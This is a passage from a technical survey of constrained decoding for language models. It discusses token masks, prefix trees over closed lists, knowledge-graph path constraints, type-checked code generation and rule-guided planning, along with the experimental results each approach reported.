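Kun Yuan's *Constraining Probability with Logic* gives a theoretical reason to prefer masks. Yuan argues that prompting, retrieved documents and training on human feedback all work by changing probabilities. Because softmax leaves every token some probability, these methods can make an error extremely unlikely but can't rule it out, a limit Yuan calls a "structural non-zero lower bound". A mask avoids this limit because it changes which tokens are available. Yuan presents this as a research agenda, not a finished engineering solution.

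The mathematics is correct, but "lower bound" wrongly suggests a fixed floor. The probability of a forbidden token is at most exp(−d), where d is the gap between its score and the highest score, and training can keep widening the gap. For example, if an answer has 1,000 tokens, a rule forbids 100,000 tokens at every step, and every forbidden score is 30 below the top one, the chance of at least one violation is at most about one in 100,000. A service that gives a million answers a day might then see nine or ten violations daily, which would be a concern. If the gap is 50, the same service would average less than one violation every 100,000 years, which is still above zero but too rare to worry about.

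The practical evidence for masks is stronger than the theoretical argument. Even after training, OpenAI's model failed to follow the schema in 7% of test cases. A mask also doesn't depend on the prompt. A hostile user may find a wording that narrows the gap between a forbidden token and the permitted ones, but no wording can give a masked token any probability. The domain certificates in the previous section are also independent of the prompt.

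A more serious problem is that a mask can exclude only what its author can specify in a rule. Yuan's argument concerns logically invalid tokens, so someone has to define what counts as invalid. A rule against missing brackets is easy to write, but a confabulation usually breaks no rule of form. It also isn't a rare event in the tail of the distribution, since when a model doesn't know a date, the wrong dates may hold nearly all of the probability.

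A demonstration by Willard and Louf happens to show that a mask can enforce an answer's format without making the answer correct. They asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, when the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a mask, it wrote that he was born in about 1895 near Paris. With a mask that allowed only a four-digit year beginning with 19, it answered 1952. Chomsky was born in 1928. The mask excluded 1895 and the false birthplace, but it still allowed a hundred years, 99 of them wrong. To exclude 1952 as well, whoever wrote the mask would have needed to know something about Chomsky's age, and someone who knew the year would not have needed to ask the model. A current model would almost certainly get the year right with or without the mask.

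Louf, Klett and Simpson (2023) titled their blog post about the method *Eliminating hallucinations (fast!) in Large Language Models with Finite State Machines*. The method does eliminate malformed numbers and missing brackets, if one counts those as hallucinations, but it doesn't eliminate incorrect birth years.

### Correct format, wrong content

Tests of constrained decoding often measure only the format. For instance, Dong and colleagues report that XGrammar raised "accuracy" from 62% to 100% on function calls (structured requests to other programs) and from 80% to 100% on XML. In both tests, an output counted as accurate if its syntax was correct.

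Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured form and content separately. The experiment tested five open models on 14 tasks. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on consumer hardware. Five tasks required JSON objects, three required data that matched a given schema, three required function calls, and three required details extracted from a business card, a receipt and a software log. Each model attempted every task without a mask, with Outlines and with XGrammar, and always took the most probable token.

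Schema validity is the percentage of outputs that followed the schema. Content accuracy is scored from 0 to 1. In the extraction tasks, it is the share of fields with the expected value. For function calls, half the score depends on choosing the right functions and half on including the required inputs.

| Model | Validity, no mask | Validity, either mask | Content, no mask | Content, Outlines | Content, XGrammar |
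|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The masks removed every formal error, though each model had made few errors because there were only 14 tasks. A validity rate of 92.9% means one invalid output, and 78.6% means three. With a mask, content accuracy ranged from 0.929 to 1.000, a large improvement for the weaker models.

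Much of that improvement may be a change of format too. On the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Both had apparently read the prices correctly, but they scored zero for content without a mask and full marks with one. Under XGrammar, each model's average score rose by about 0.07, which equals one task out of 14, so the receipt accounts for their whole gain.

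Chavan wondered whether a mask could make up for a model's small size. With XGrammar, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.986, far higher than the unmasked 3-billion-parameter Llama's 0.777. But the same mask also raised the larger model's score to 0.991, slightly above the smaller model's. XGrammar and Outlines differed more in speed than in results. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema, while Outlines averaged 2 to 5 seconds and once took 19.5 seconds.

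The content scores are probably too high. Chavan supplied expected answers for only the six extraction and function-calling tasks, but the averages appear to cover all 14, so any valid output on the other eight seems to have received full marks regardless of its content. None of the task categories tests recall of facts about the world, where confabulation is most common.

Qwen3-4B followed every schema without help, so it had nothing to gain from a mask. The same seems to be true of larger models. *OmniStruct* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with and without OpenAI's mask on 15 collections of tasks, which included extracting names from text, filling in tables and solving school mathematics problems. An answer counted as wrong if it could not be read as JSON or lacked a required field. The mask raised the score on five collections and lowered it on ten, never by more than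 3.3 points. If a model already gets the format right almost every time, a mask for the format has little effect on the quality of its answers.

One of Chavan's cases shows the kind of error that remains with masking. The task asked for a web search and an email, which required two function calls, but Qwen3-0.6B always called only the search. It scored 0.2 out of 1 on this task both without a mask and with either mask. The schema required at least one call, so an output with a single call was valid. This omission was the only reason Qwen3-0.6B fell short of full accuracy under XGrammar.

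With XGrammar, the 1-billion-parameter Llama made both calls and included every required input. It received full marks, but the body of its email read only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue" because the scoring checked that the email had a body but not what the body contained. A stricter schema could have required two calls, which would have forced Qwen3-0.6B to add a second one. It could also have set a minimum length for the email, but Llama could have met that requirement by listing more numbers.

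## Restricting names, identifiers and relations to a closed list

A mask that enforces only a format lets a model fill each field with anything of the right type, including a wrong birth year or an email made of numbers. Developers who know the permitted values in advance can allow only those, as in the earlier example of references from a library catalogue. This is the simplest way to bound what an output refers to.

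### From a list to a prefix tree

Software first arranges the list as a prefix tree, or trie, in which names that begin the same way share a path until they differ. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, give the example of a list whose entries are "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records". In their toy vocabulary, the mask allows only the token "medical" at the start. It then allows "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec", and the model's choice among them determines the rest of the name. If one name is the beginning of another, as "get" is of "get_user", the tree marks the end of "get" as a point where the model may stop or continue.

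The tree is an automaton like those in the previous section, but without loops. Long lists used to be a practical problem. OpenAI allows at most 1,000 options, Xu and Bouyarmane report that Google's Gemini fails at about 120, and they infer a limit of a few hundred for Anthropic from the time it allows for preparing a schema. By comparison, the 2026 edition of ICD-10-CM, the diagnosis codes that American hospitals use in billing, has 74,719 entries. Xu and Bouyarmane's program works out the permitted tokens for every point in the tree beforehand and prepares a list of 100,000 entries in 67 milliseconds, so list length is no longer much of an obstacle for developers who run their own models.

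*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) describes GENRE, a system that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles. In the sentence "In 1503, Leonardo began painting the Mona Lisa", for example, it should link "Leonardo" to the article "Leonardo da Vinci". GENRE writes the article's title token by token, and a tree of about six million titles prevents it from writing one that does not exist. To cover a new article, an operator only has to add its title to the tree.

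De Cao and colleagues measured how much the tree helped on six collections of texts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the system's links that were right with the share of the right links that it found. GENRE averaged 79.6 out of 100 with no constraint and 85.1 with the tree of all titles. It averaged 88.8 when the tree contained only a short list of plausible candidates for each name, because it had fewer wrong titles to choose from. With the tree, every title GENRE wrote belonged to a real article, but some of its links still went to the wrong article.

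*GenTUS* (Lin, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) restricts combinations as well as names. The program simulates a customer to train systems that book hotels and taxis. Each of its actions has four parts, for example "inform, hotel, area, north". An ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things and relations in a domain, determines which parts can go together. The program builds a graph from the ontology and the customer's goal, and the model has to follow a path through that graph. An earlier simulator without this restriction often produced actions that its ontology ruled out. Developers can also switch to a new ontology without retraining the model, because the ontology is an input and not part of the model.

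The graph in GenTUS restricts only the action. The program also writes an English sentence to go with the action, so Lin and colleagues separately measured how often that sentence left out a detail or made one up.

### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities linked by named relations, and a chain of links can answer a question that no single fact answers. For example, a graph may record that the historian Niall Ferguson has a child called Thomas, and that Thomas has a parent called Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Together, these links can answer the question of who Ferguson's wife is. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain a method that forces a model to reason only along links that exist in the graph.

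Luo and colleagues' software finds the entities in the question and collects every path of up to two steps that starts from them. It writes each path as a line of text and puts all the lines into a prefix tree. A small language model that the team trained for the task then writes ten paths under the tree's mask. After each path, the mask switches off and the model writes a tentative answer. A larger model then uses the ten paths and their tentative answers to write the reply.

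The formula for the small model shows where the bound ends. For a question q, a path w and a tentative answer a,

P(a, w | q) = P(a | q, w) · Π_i P(w_i | q, w_1 … w_(i−1)) · C(w_1 … w_i)

C is 1 if the text so far is the beginning of some path in the tree, and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the probability of every token in the path, but not P(a | q, w), the probability of the answer, so the answer is unrestricted. The larger model's reply is also unrestricted.

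Luo and colleagues tested the method on two question sets, WebQSP and the harder CWQ, using the general-knowledge graph Freebase. They then removed the mask and examined the questions that the system still answered correctly. The mask had guaranteed that every path existed in the graph. Without it, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ came with a path that existed, so the model had at least partly made up the reasoning behind more than half of them. For example, when asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unmasked model wrote that he was born in Tampa and then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama".

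Although the mask improved the explanations on CWQ, removing it hardly changed the share of questions the system answered correctly. On WebQSP, that share fell significantly without the mask. In their survey of the field, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that the figures for explanations and correct answers measure different properties.

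The system still made many errors. With ChatGPT as the larger model, it gave at least one correct answer to 92.6% of WebQSP questions and 72.7% of CWQ questions. This measure is generous because the system can give several answers to one question. On CWQ, only about 61% of its answers were correct.

The mask does little by itself, as another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows. They kept the mask but replaced the small trained model with an ordinary Llama 3.1 of the same size. All the paths were still real, but the system found a correct answer to only 28% of WebQSP questions. ChatGPT alone, with no graph, managed 59%, so true but irrelevant facts can apparently be worse than none.

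The full system failed for the same reason when asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented. It followed a real path to the jurisdiction of her office and answered "Queensland", but the correct answer was the district of South Brisbane.

Liu and colleagues describe several successors. Decoding on Graph updates its tree while the model writes, so it need not collect all paths in advance. FiDeLiS also takes into account how relevant each possible step is to the question. OntGQA admits only types and relations that fit an ontology. Conformal Path Reasoning adds a statistical guarantee about a set of paths, which assumes that new questions resemble those used to calibrate it. None of these checks establishes that a path fits the question, which Liu and colleagues treat as a separate requirement. In *The Path Matters* (2026), a model chooses from a numbered list of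 legal moves and software carries out each move. The evaluation scores the route separately from the answer, so it can detect a wrong route even when the answer is right.

Questions from ordinary users make the choice of path harder because people do not know how the graph names its relations. *HiddenPathQA* (2026) gives the example "Which condition could Andrew have due to family history?" To answer it, a system has to follow the relation "father" twice, but the question mentions no parents. A system that plans from the wording tends to look for a relation such as "medical condition" or "cause of death". A mask would allow either relation if the graph contains it.

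### Identifiers that models invent

Programs use online services such as Slack or Google Calendar through an API, which is a set of requests that the service accepts. Each request goes to an endpoint, meaning a web address combined with a method such as "get" or "post". Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, gave 24 open models 395 tasks for four services and had them write the code for each request. On average, the models invented an endpoint in 31% of cases and wrote a correct request in only 13%. (The averages leave out models that never produced code that would run.)

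Maninger and colleagues first tried searching the service's documentation and adding the five most relevant endpoints to the prompt. This reduced invented endpoints by 82% and raised the share of correct requests to 22%. However, the models tended to use too many of the settings they had been shown, such as Asana's "opt_pretty", an optional setting that makes responses easier to read during debugging.

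They also translated the documentation into a mask that allowed only documented endpoints and, for each endpoint, only its own parameters. No model could then invent either, and correct requests rose to 28%. About 81% of requests would run, so roughly half of all requests would run but were still wrong. When the prompt gave the right endpoint and the model only had to fill in the parameters, the mask raised the average share of correct requests from 26% to 57%.

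Combining the mask with the documentation search gave the best single results. The largest DeepSeek-Coder model reached 67% when it had to write the whole request, and a Qwen2.5-Coder model reached 73% when the prompt supplied the endpoint. Maninger and colleagues still consider the mask alone safer, because the combination made more of the models worse. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better with or without a mask.

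Invented software packages are a security risk. Programmers install packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If models keep recommending a package that does not exist, an attacker can publish malware under that name. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist.

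An earlier study that put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024 found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between the two groups has closed. The best rate has barely changed, from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in the earlier study to 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the new one. All five recent models also invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

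*PackMonitor* (2026) masks tokens during decoding so that, while writing a package name, the model can choose only those that continue a name on an official list. Invented packages fell to zero for every model and setting in the tests. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes methods that act during decoding as comparatively little explored. It notes that extra training strongly reduces invented packages and that making sampling less random is not enough by itself.

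Medical billing codes suit a prefix tree because they are short and come from an official list. A tree of all 74,719 diagnosis codes would exclude any code that does not exist. But it would allow both E10.9 and E11.9, the codes for type 1 and type 2 diabetes without complications, so a model that confused the two would produce a valid code for the wrong disease.

Literature and legal references need more care because they have several parts. If authors, titles and years each have their own list, a model can still attach a real author to a real title that someone else wrote. The tree has to contain complete references, just as the clinic's bound had to contain pairs of doctors and days. A tree of this kind would have blocked the non-existent sources in Deloitte's report to the Australian government. It would not have blocked the fake quotation from a judgment, because a list of judgments does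 not contain their text. (Whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it is a matter for a later section.)

### A standard validator that ignores unknown terms

A system can look up each identifier after the model has finished, instead of using a mask. This works only if the checking program tests whether the identifier exists. Engineers who build knowledge graphs often check new data with SHACL, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that does not normally perform that test.

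Fabio Rovai demonstrated the gap in Tesseract Academy's *The open-world hole*. He used three public vocabularies: schema.org, which websites use to describe their content; IES4, a British government vocabulary; and a pair of biomedical ontologies. For each, he generated 100 small graphs that used only declared terms and 100 copies with one or two invented terms added. SHACL accepted all 300 copies with invented terms. A second program that checked whether the vocabulary declared each term rejected all 300 and accepted every original.

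SHACL applies rules called shapes, each of which covers only certain items and properties. For example, a shape might require every offer to have a price. If a model writes "priceBracket" where schema.org has "priceRange", no shape mentions the invented property, so SHACL does not check it. SHACL can reject unlisted properties, but every shape must then list all the properties it permits. This option still does not check whether an item's type, such as "MerchandiseOffer", exists.

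Both perfect scores follow from how Rovai set up the test. The second program looks for terms that are absent from the vocabulary, and he had confirmed that each invented term was absent. The shapes did not cover those terms. The test shows that the gap exists but does not measure how often models produce such terms, because the invented terms did not come from a model. Tesseract Academy also develops the program that caught them, although it has published the data and code for others to run.

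Churilov's package study provides independent evidence on this kind of check. It used names that models had actually produced, and its results were less tidy. Earlier versions of the study compared the names with fixed lists from 2025. In November 2026 Churilov repeated the comparison with the live registries and excluded several kinds of false alarm, and the measured rate of invented names fell by about a fifth for every model. Some packages had joined the registries after the lists were made. In other cases the code was correct but used a different name from the registry. For example, programmers install "scikit-image" but write "skimage" in their programs.

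Rovai also compared checking with training. According to Tesseract Academy's *The missing box*, extra training on IES4 reduced a model's rate of invented terms from 93.7% to 1.0%, but the model still invented plausible spellings in unfamiliar scenarios. Telling it that a term was invalid did not always help, because it could not guess the right one. A mask would have forced it to use a declared term, but not necessarily the right one.

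### Items that exist but are wrong

Xu and Bouyarmane tested their prefix tree on Banking77, a task in which a model sorts customers' messages to a bank into several dozen categories. The table divides the answers into three groups, and its last two columns are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and validity.

| Model | Tree | Correct category | Real but wrong category | No such category |
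|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 48.8% | 29.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 56.8% | 43.2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | no | 78.2% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | yes | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |

The tree made both models more accurate. It also raised the share of real but wrong categories, by 14 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 7 for gpt-oss-20b. It replaced about twice as many invented categories with wrong ones as with correct ones.

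Whether this is an improvement depends on what would otherwise have happened to the invalid answers. If the bank's software fails to recognise a category, it can pass the message to an employee. If the category is real but wrong, the message goes to the wrong department and nothing signals an error. A bank that already catches invalid answers would therefore gain some correct ones from the tree and lose a larger number of warnings. A bank with no such check would simply gain. (On a similar task, CLINC150, the tree lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72.4% to 63.0%. A later section covers how restrictions affect accuracy, and what happens when a list has no option for "none of these".)

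A real but wrong software package name can be dangerous. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes tests of coding models that run on a programmer's own computer. A classifier flagged a package name as suspect 179 times, counting repeats of the same name. In half of these cases the package did not exist, and in the other half it was on PyPI but had suspicious metadata. The packages on PyPI included "faiss", which resembles the established packages "faiss-cpu" and "faiss-gpu". Some of the flagged packages on PyPI may well be harmless, but a mask based on the registry would allow all of them, and it would also allow a slopsquatter's package as soon as the attacker registered it.

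Churilov found that people published packages under about 1% of the invented package names within six months, and that one of those packages contained malware. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages, which the registries later removed.

Rovai acknowledges the same limit for his vocabulary check, calling proof that a term exists "the floor, not the ceiling". Tesseract Academy's *Beyond existence* gives the example of data that labels a document as a person and gives it a date of birth. Every term exists, but the statement makes no sense. Many vocabularies also specify what kinds of things each property can apply to, and software can use these rules to catch this error. The next section covers such rules.

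### Incomplete and outdated lists

A closed list can also exclude the right answer. Luo and colleagues' system failed when someone asked who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*. The graph did not record that William Roache plays him, and the system answered "Ken Barlow". *TRIAGE* (2026) calls this a silent failure, because the output does not show whether the graph or the model was at fault.

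A fact in the graph can still be out of reach. When software collects only two-step paths, an answer three steps away never enters the tree. Allowing longer paths does not necessarily help. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy on WebQSP peaked at two steps and fell at three and four, probably because the additional paths made the right one harder to pick out.

*MissDiag* (2026) compares several types of question-answering system on graphs with missing facts and finds that losing facts next to the answer harms performance most consistently. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) proposes treating a missing fact as unknown rather than false. The clinic's blank cells pose the same problem. The paper's method discards only candidates that contradict the graph and scores the rest by how well the graph supports them. It still assumes that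 every recorded fact is true and that the graph contains every candidate.

*Explore-over-Graph* (2026) goes further and tries to recover the missing links. On incomplete graphs, it outperformed other methods that need no special training, and most of its remaining errors came from failing to find evidence rather than choosing badly among the evidence it found. But recovered links are inferences, so a system that accepts them is no longer limited to recorded facts.

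A list's completeness and reliability depend largely on who maintains it. Freebase, the graph in Luo and colleagues' main tests, has not been updated since Google closed it in 2016. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services publish the billing codes in yearly editions, so a mask built from last year's edition can block this year's new codes. Companies write the documentation for their own APIs and change it when they like. In biomedicine, the OBO Foundry community requires every term to have one meaning and a permanent identifier. PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address publish a package and don't review first uploads, which keeps their lists current but lets malware in. Careful review keeps out bad entries but delays good ones.

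Supporters of closed lists can reply that the lists remove the error users find hardest to spot. Tesseract Academy's *Foundry-grade guarantees for machine-authored ontologies* makes this case with biological identifiers. In the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do, GO:0006915 stands for apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. A reader cannot tell from the digits alone whether a similar code exists.

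The argument is convincing only for readers who never look anything up. Readers who do can catch an invented code more easily than a wrong one. A search immediately shows that an invented code does not exist, and an invented package usually fails to install. A wrong code leads to a genuine entry, so readers notice the mistake only if they know which entry the text should have cited. Software can detect invented codes and packages without understanding the text.

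A system that uses a mask can still keep part of the warning that an invented name would have given. At each masked step, it can record the feasible mass, which is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens before masking. It can then send answers with low values to a person. If a model was about to write E11.7, which is not a diagnosis code, the feasible mass would drop at the last digit, but it would stay high if the model confidently wrote E11.9, a code for type 2 diabetes, for a patient with type 1.

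## Enforcing rules about meaning in code and formal languages

A closed list works when someone can write down the permitted names in advance. In a computer program, the permitted names change as the model writes, because every new variable adds one. Software that enforces a rule about those names must track what the text so far means. Researchers have done this for programming languages and for plans written in a formal notation.

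### What a grammar cannot express

Most masks use context-free grammars, in which each rule describes how to build one kind of phrase regardless of what surrounds it. Such a grammar can require every bracket to have a partner, but it can't require a string of a's to be followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's. A pushdown automaton can match the b's to the a's by removing one item from its stack for each b, but then the stack is empty when the c's begin.

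The rule that a variable must be declared before it is used causes a similar problem. A program can introduce a name of any length, and every later use must repeat it exactly. A context-free grammar can require a name at a certain point, but it cannot restrict that name to those the program has declared.

For a plan, the rule might be "never enter a blocked square". Whether the move "up" is legal depends on the map and on all the moves so far. An engineer could build an automaton for one small map, with a state for each free square, but would need a different automaton for each new map. This approach soon becomes impractical if the plan also rearranges objects. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a robot hand stacks blocks, ten blocks can stand in more than 58 million arrangements.

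Stronger formalisms keep a record of facts alongside the grammar. A type system records which variables exist and what kind of value each one holds. An answer set grammar attaches logical rules to phrases, and these rules can refer to the state of a puzzle or to other parts of the text.

### Looking for a lawful completion

A partial program is hard to check against a rule because the next few characters can change its meaning. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) represents it as the set of all programs that begin that way. It allows a token if, once the token is added, at least one program in the resulting set obeys the rule.

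ChopChop's example asks for a sum of odd integers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written "1+2", and its two most likely next tokens are "+" and "2". ChopChop allows another "2" because the number could still become 221, and 1+221 meets both conditions. It blocks "+" because that would leave 2, an even number, as a finished term that no continuation could remove.

To reach this decision, ChopChop first works out how to read the last characters, here as a complete 2 or as the beginning of a longer number. It then represents every program that could follow. There are infinitely many, so it stores them as a structure that refers back to itself, much as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number" covers all sums in one line. Next, it applies functions called pruners, which the developer writes. One pruner removes programs that contain even numbers, and another removes those with odd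 totals. Finally, ChopChop checks whether any program is left. In symbols, for a text p and a rule φ,

p can be completed ⇔ there is a program t in Space(p) such that φ(t) holds

Nagy and colleagues prove two results about this procedure. One is soundness, which means that every output obeys the rule, as long as software can reliably check the rule on a finished program. ChopChop runs that check before it returns anything, so the guarantee holds even if the test on unfinished text accepts some beginnings that can't lead to a valid program. As with other masks, the model can still run out of time before it finishes.

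Under the completeness result, ChopChop can produce every valid program that the model could have produced alone, with at least the same probability, as long as the test on unfinished text never rejects a beginning that has a valid completion. The proof covers two common sampling methods, which draw from the k most probable tokens or from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, but it does not extend to every search strategy.

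A test that lets everything through meets the condition for completeness but prevents no errors. A test that blocks every dead end and no good programs is often impossible, even when software can check any finished program. Suppose, for example, that a text must state a theorem and then prove it. A program can check a finished proof line by line. But to decide whether an unfinished text has a valid completion, it would have to determine whether the theorem has a proof, which no algorithm can do for every theorem. Developers therefore have to choose between a test that admits some dead ends and one that blocks some good programs.

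In one experiment, Nagy and colleagues asked models to rewrite ten small programs without changing what they compute. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so ChopChop accepted only rewrites it could derive from the original using a fixed set of algebraic rules, such as x+y = y+x. The team ran each program on three models of 6.7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperatures, for a total of 150 runs per method.

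| Method | Equivalent program, plain prompt | Equivalent program, prompt with code markers |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 of 150 | 26 of 150 |
| Grammar mask | 0 of 150 | 39 of 150 |
| ChopChop | 118 of 150 | 124 of 150 |

The zeros exaggerate the models' weakness, because an answer counted as wrong if it included any added explanation. The models did somewhat better in the second column, where the prompt encouraged them to mark off the code from the surrounding text.

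In the test's small language, a row of names counts as a function call, so the grammar mask accepted the sentence "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program" as code. ChopChop rejects it because the original program contains no such names. In another case, a model under the grammar mask rewrote "start + (end - start) * scale" but left out the first "start +". The result was a valid program for a different formula, which ChopChop would not have accepted as complete.

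### Types, and the cost of blocking valid programs

Few developers have a reference program to compare with, but many programming languages have a type system. For example, TypeScript, a widely used version of JavaScript, distinguishes numbers from text, and its compiler reports an error when a program confuses them. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that type errors made up 94% of the compile errors in TypeScript code from open models, so a grammar mask can prevent only the other 6%.

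In one example from Mündler and colleagues, a partly written program stores a number under the name "num" and ends with "parseInt(num". The token "ber" would turn "num" into "number", a name the program never declared. The continuation ", 10)" would pass a number to parseInt, which expects text, and the model CodeLlama 34B wrote this when unconstrained. A grammar permits both continuations. Their software searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds ".toString()", and steers the model to it.

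Testing the whole vocabulary at each step, as a grammar mask does, took more than five minutes on every task. The software therefore tests only the token that the model has drawn, and has the model draw another if that token fails. With the smallest model, the first token drawn passed 99.4% of the time.

Mündler and colleagues tested six models of 2 to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. When models wrote programs or translated them from Python, the type check cut compile errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed the exercises' tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms for new programs and 5.0% for translations. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, went from 103 compile errors to 44 on HumanEval, but its pass rate rose only from 29.1% to 30.2%. Most of the programs that compiled because of the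 check still failed the tests. With the check, generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

Even these gains depend on the set-up. The software covers only part of TypeScript, so the team imitated a checker for the full language by keeping every program that compiled without help and using the type check only to regenerate the ones that failed. The type check therefore could not harm programs that already compiled.

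In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran the same software on the same six models but applied the type check to every program. The models passed fewer tests with the check than without it in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. Qwen2.5 32B's score on HumanEval at the lowest temperature fell from 82.3% without the check to 72.3% with it.

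The cause was that the checker rejects some valid code. In one exercise, Gemma 2 2B began to call a function named "isPalindrome" that it was going to define later. TypeScript allows this, but the checker does not. After "is", the model had to complete the name of an existing function, so it wrote "isNaN", which tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it reached the time or length limit. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without it.

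ChopChop's type check, by contrast, keeps every well-typed program in the part of TypeScript that it covers but lets some dead ends through. That part is small and can express solutions to only 72 of 809 exercises. On those exercises, across all models and temperatures, 72% of programs compiled with no constraint, 60% with only a grammar mask, 86% with ChopChop and 96% with Mündler and colleagues' software. The grammar mask lowered the rate because it excluded valid TypeScript outside the small subset. Nagy and colleagues counted programs that compiled, not programs that passed tests, so the comparison doesn't show which tool produces more working code. ChopChop's type check also slowed generation, adding between 107 and 173 milliseconds per token to the 81 that the largest model normally needed.

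Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple format for settings files, to test the effect of a checker that blocks nothing valid. A mask for the full TOML grammar raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B. Qwen2.5 32B gained one percentage point, and the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next gained nothing. The team then banned the optional space before an equals sign, which ruled out no content because every file can be written without it. Qwen3-Coder-Next's share of exactly correct files still fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because the model ran out of time.

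It therefore makes sense to use an incomplete checker as Mündler and colleagues did in their experiment, where the model first writes freely and the checker constrains a second attempt only if the first fails to compile. Stronger models will need that second attempt less often.

### Valid plans and useful plans

A planning puzzle has both rules and a goal, so it is easy to distinguish allowed outputs from useful ones. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) uses an answer set grammar for the rules and a search procedure for the goal.

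The grammar for Blocksworld allows "pickup" only when the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it. A background section records the starting position. At each step, a logic solver checks which tokens can extend the plan without breaking a condition. This leaves 1 to 15 choices from a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens.

Albinhassan and colleagues illustrate the difference with three blocks on a table and the goal of putting red on blue and blue on green. A plan that picks up red and then green fits the grammar but breaks a rule, because the hand holds one block at a time. A plan that stacks blue on red and green on blue obeys every rule and builds the wrong tower. To find a plan that works, SEM-CTRL uses Monte Carlo tree search. It extends a promising beginning, lets the model complete the plan, and scores the result:

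R = 1 if the plan is valid and ρ = 0; otherwise R = −ρ

Here ρ measures the distance to the goal, with a penalty for long plans. The scores determine which beginnings the search explores next.

The tests included 600 Blocksworld problems, small Sudokus, strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, and a puzzle that involves colouring a graph with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The models were versions of Llama 3 with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. For comparison, the team ran the Llama models without rules, both with a single attempt and with the best of many. They also ran three commercial or open reasoning models. The table gives the share of problems solved.

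| Model and method | a, b, c strings | Graph colouring | Sudoku 4×4 | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, one attempt | 3.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 1B, best of many | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 1B, SEM-CTRL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% |
| Llama 70B, one attempt | 30.0% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama 70B, best of many | 71.1% | 100% | 80.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama 70B, SEM-CTRL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
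| o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) | 93.3% | 75.0% | 100% | 98.5% |

A further experiment on 50 Blocksworld problems separated the effect of the rules from that of the search. With the rules alone, every plan from the 1-billion-parameter model was valid, but only 6% reached the goal. Search without the rules solved 12% of the problems, and the two together solved 76%.

The experiment suggests that exact rules and a computable goal can make up for a weak model. It does not show that a tiny model with SEM-CTRL reasons as well as o4-mini, because SEM-CTRL had a solver that checked every token and an exact measure of progress, and o4-mini had neither. For Blocksworld, part of that measure came from Pyperplan, a conventional planning program that can search for plans without a language model.

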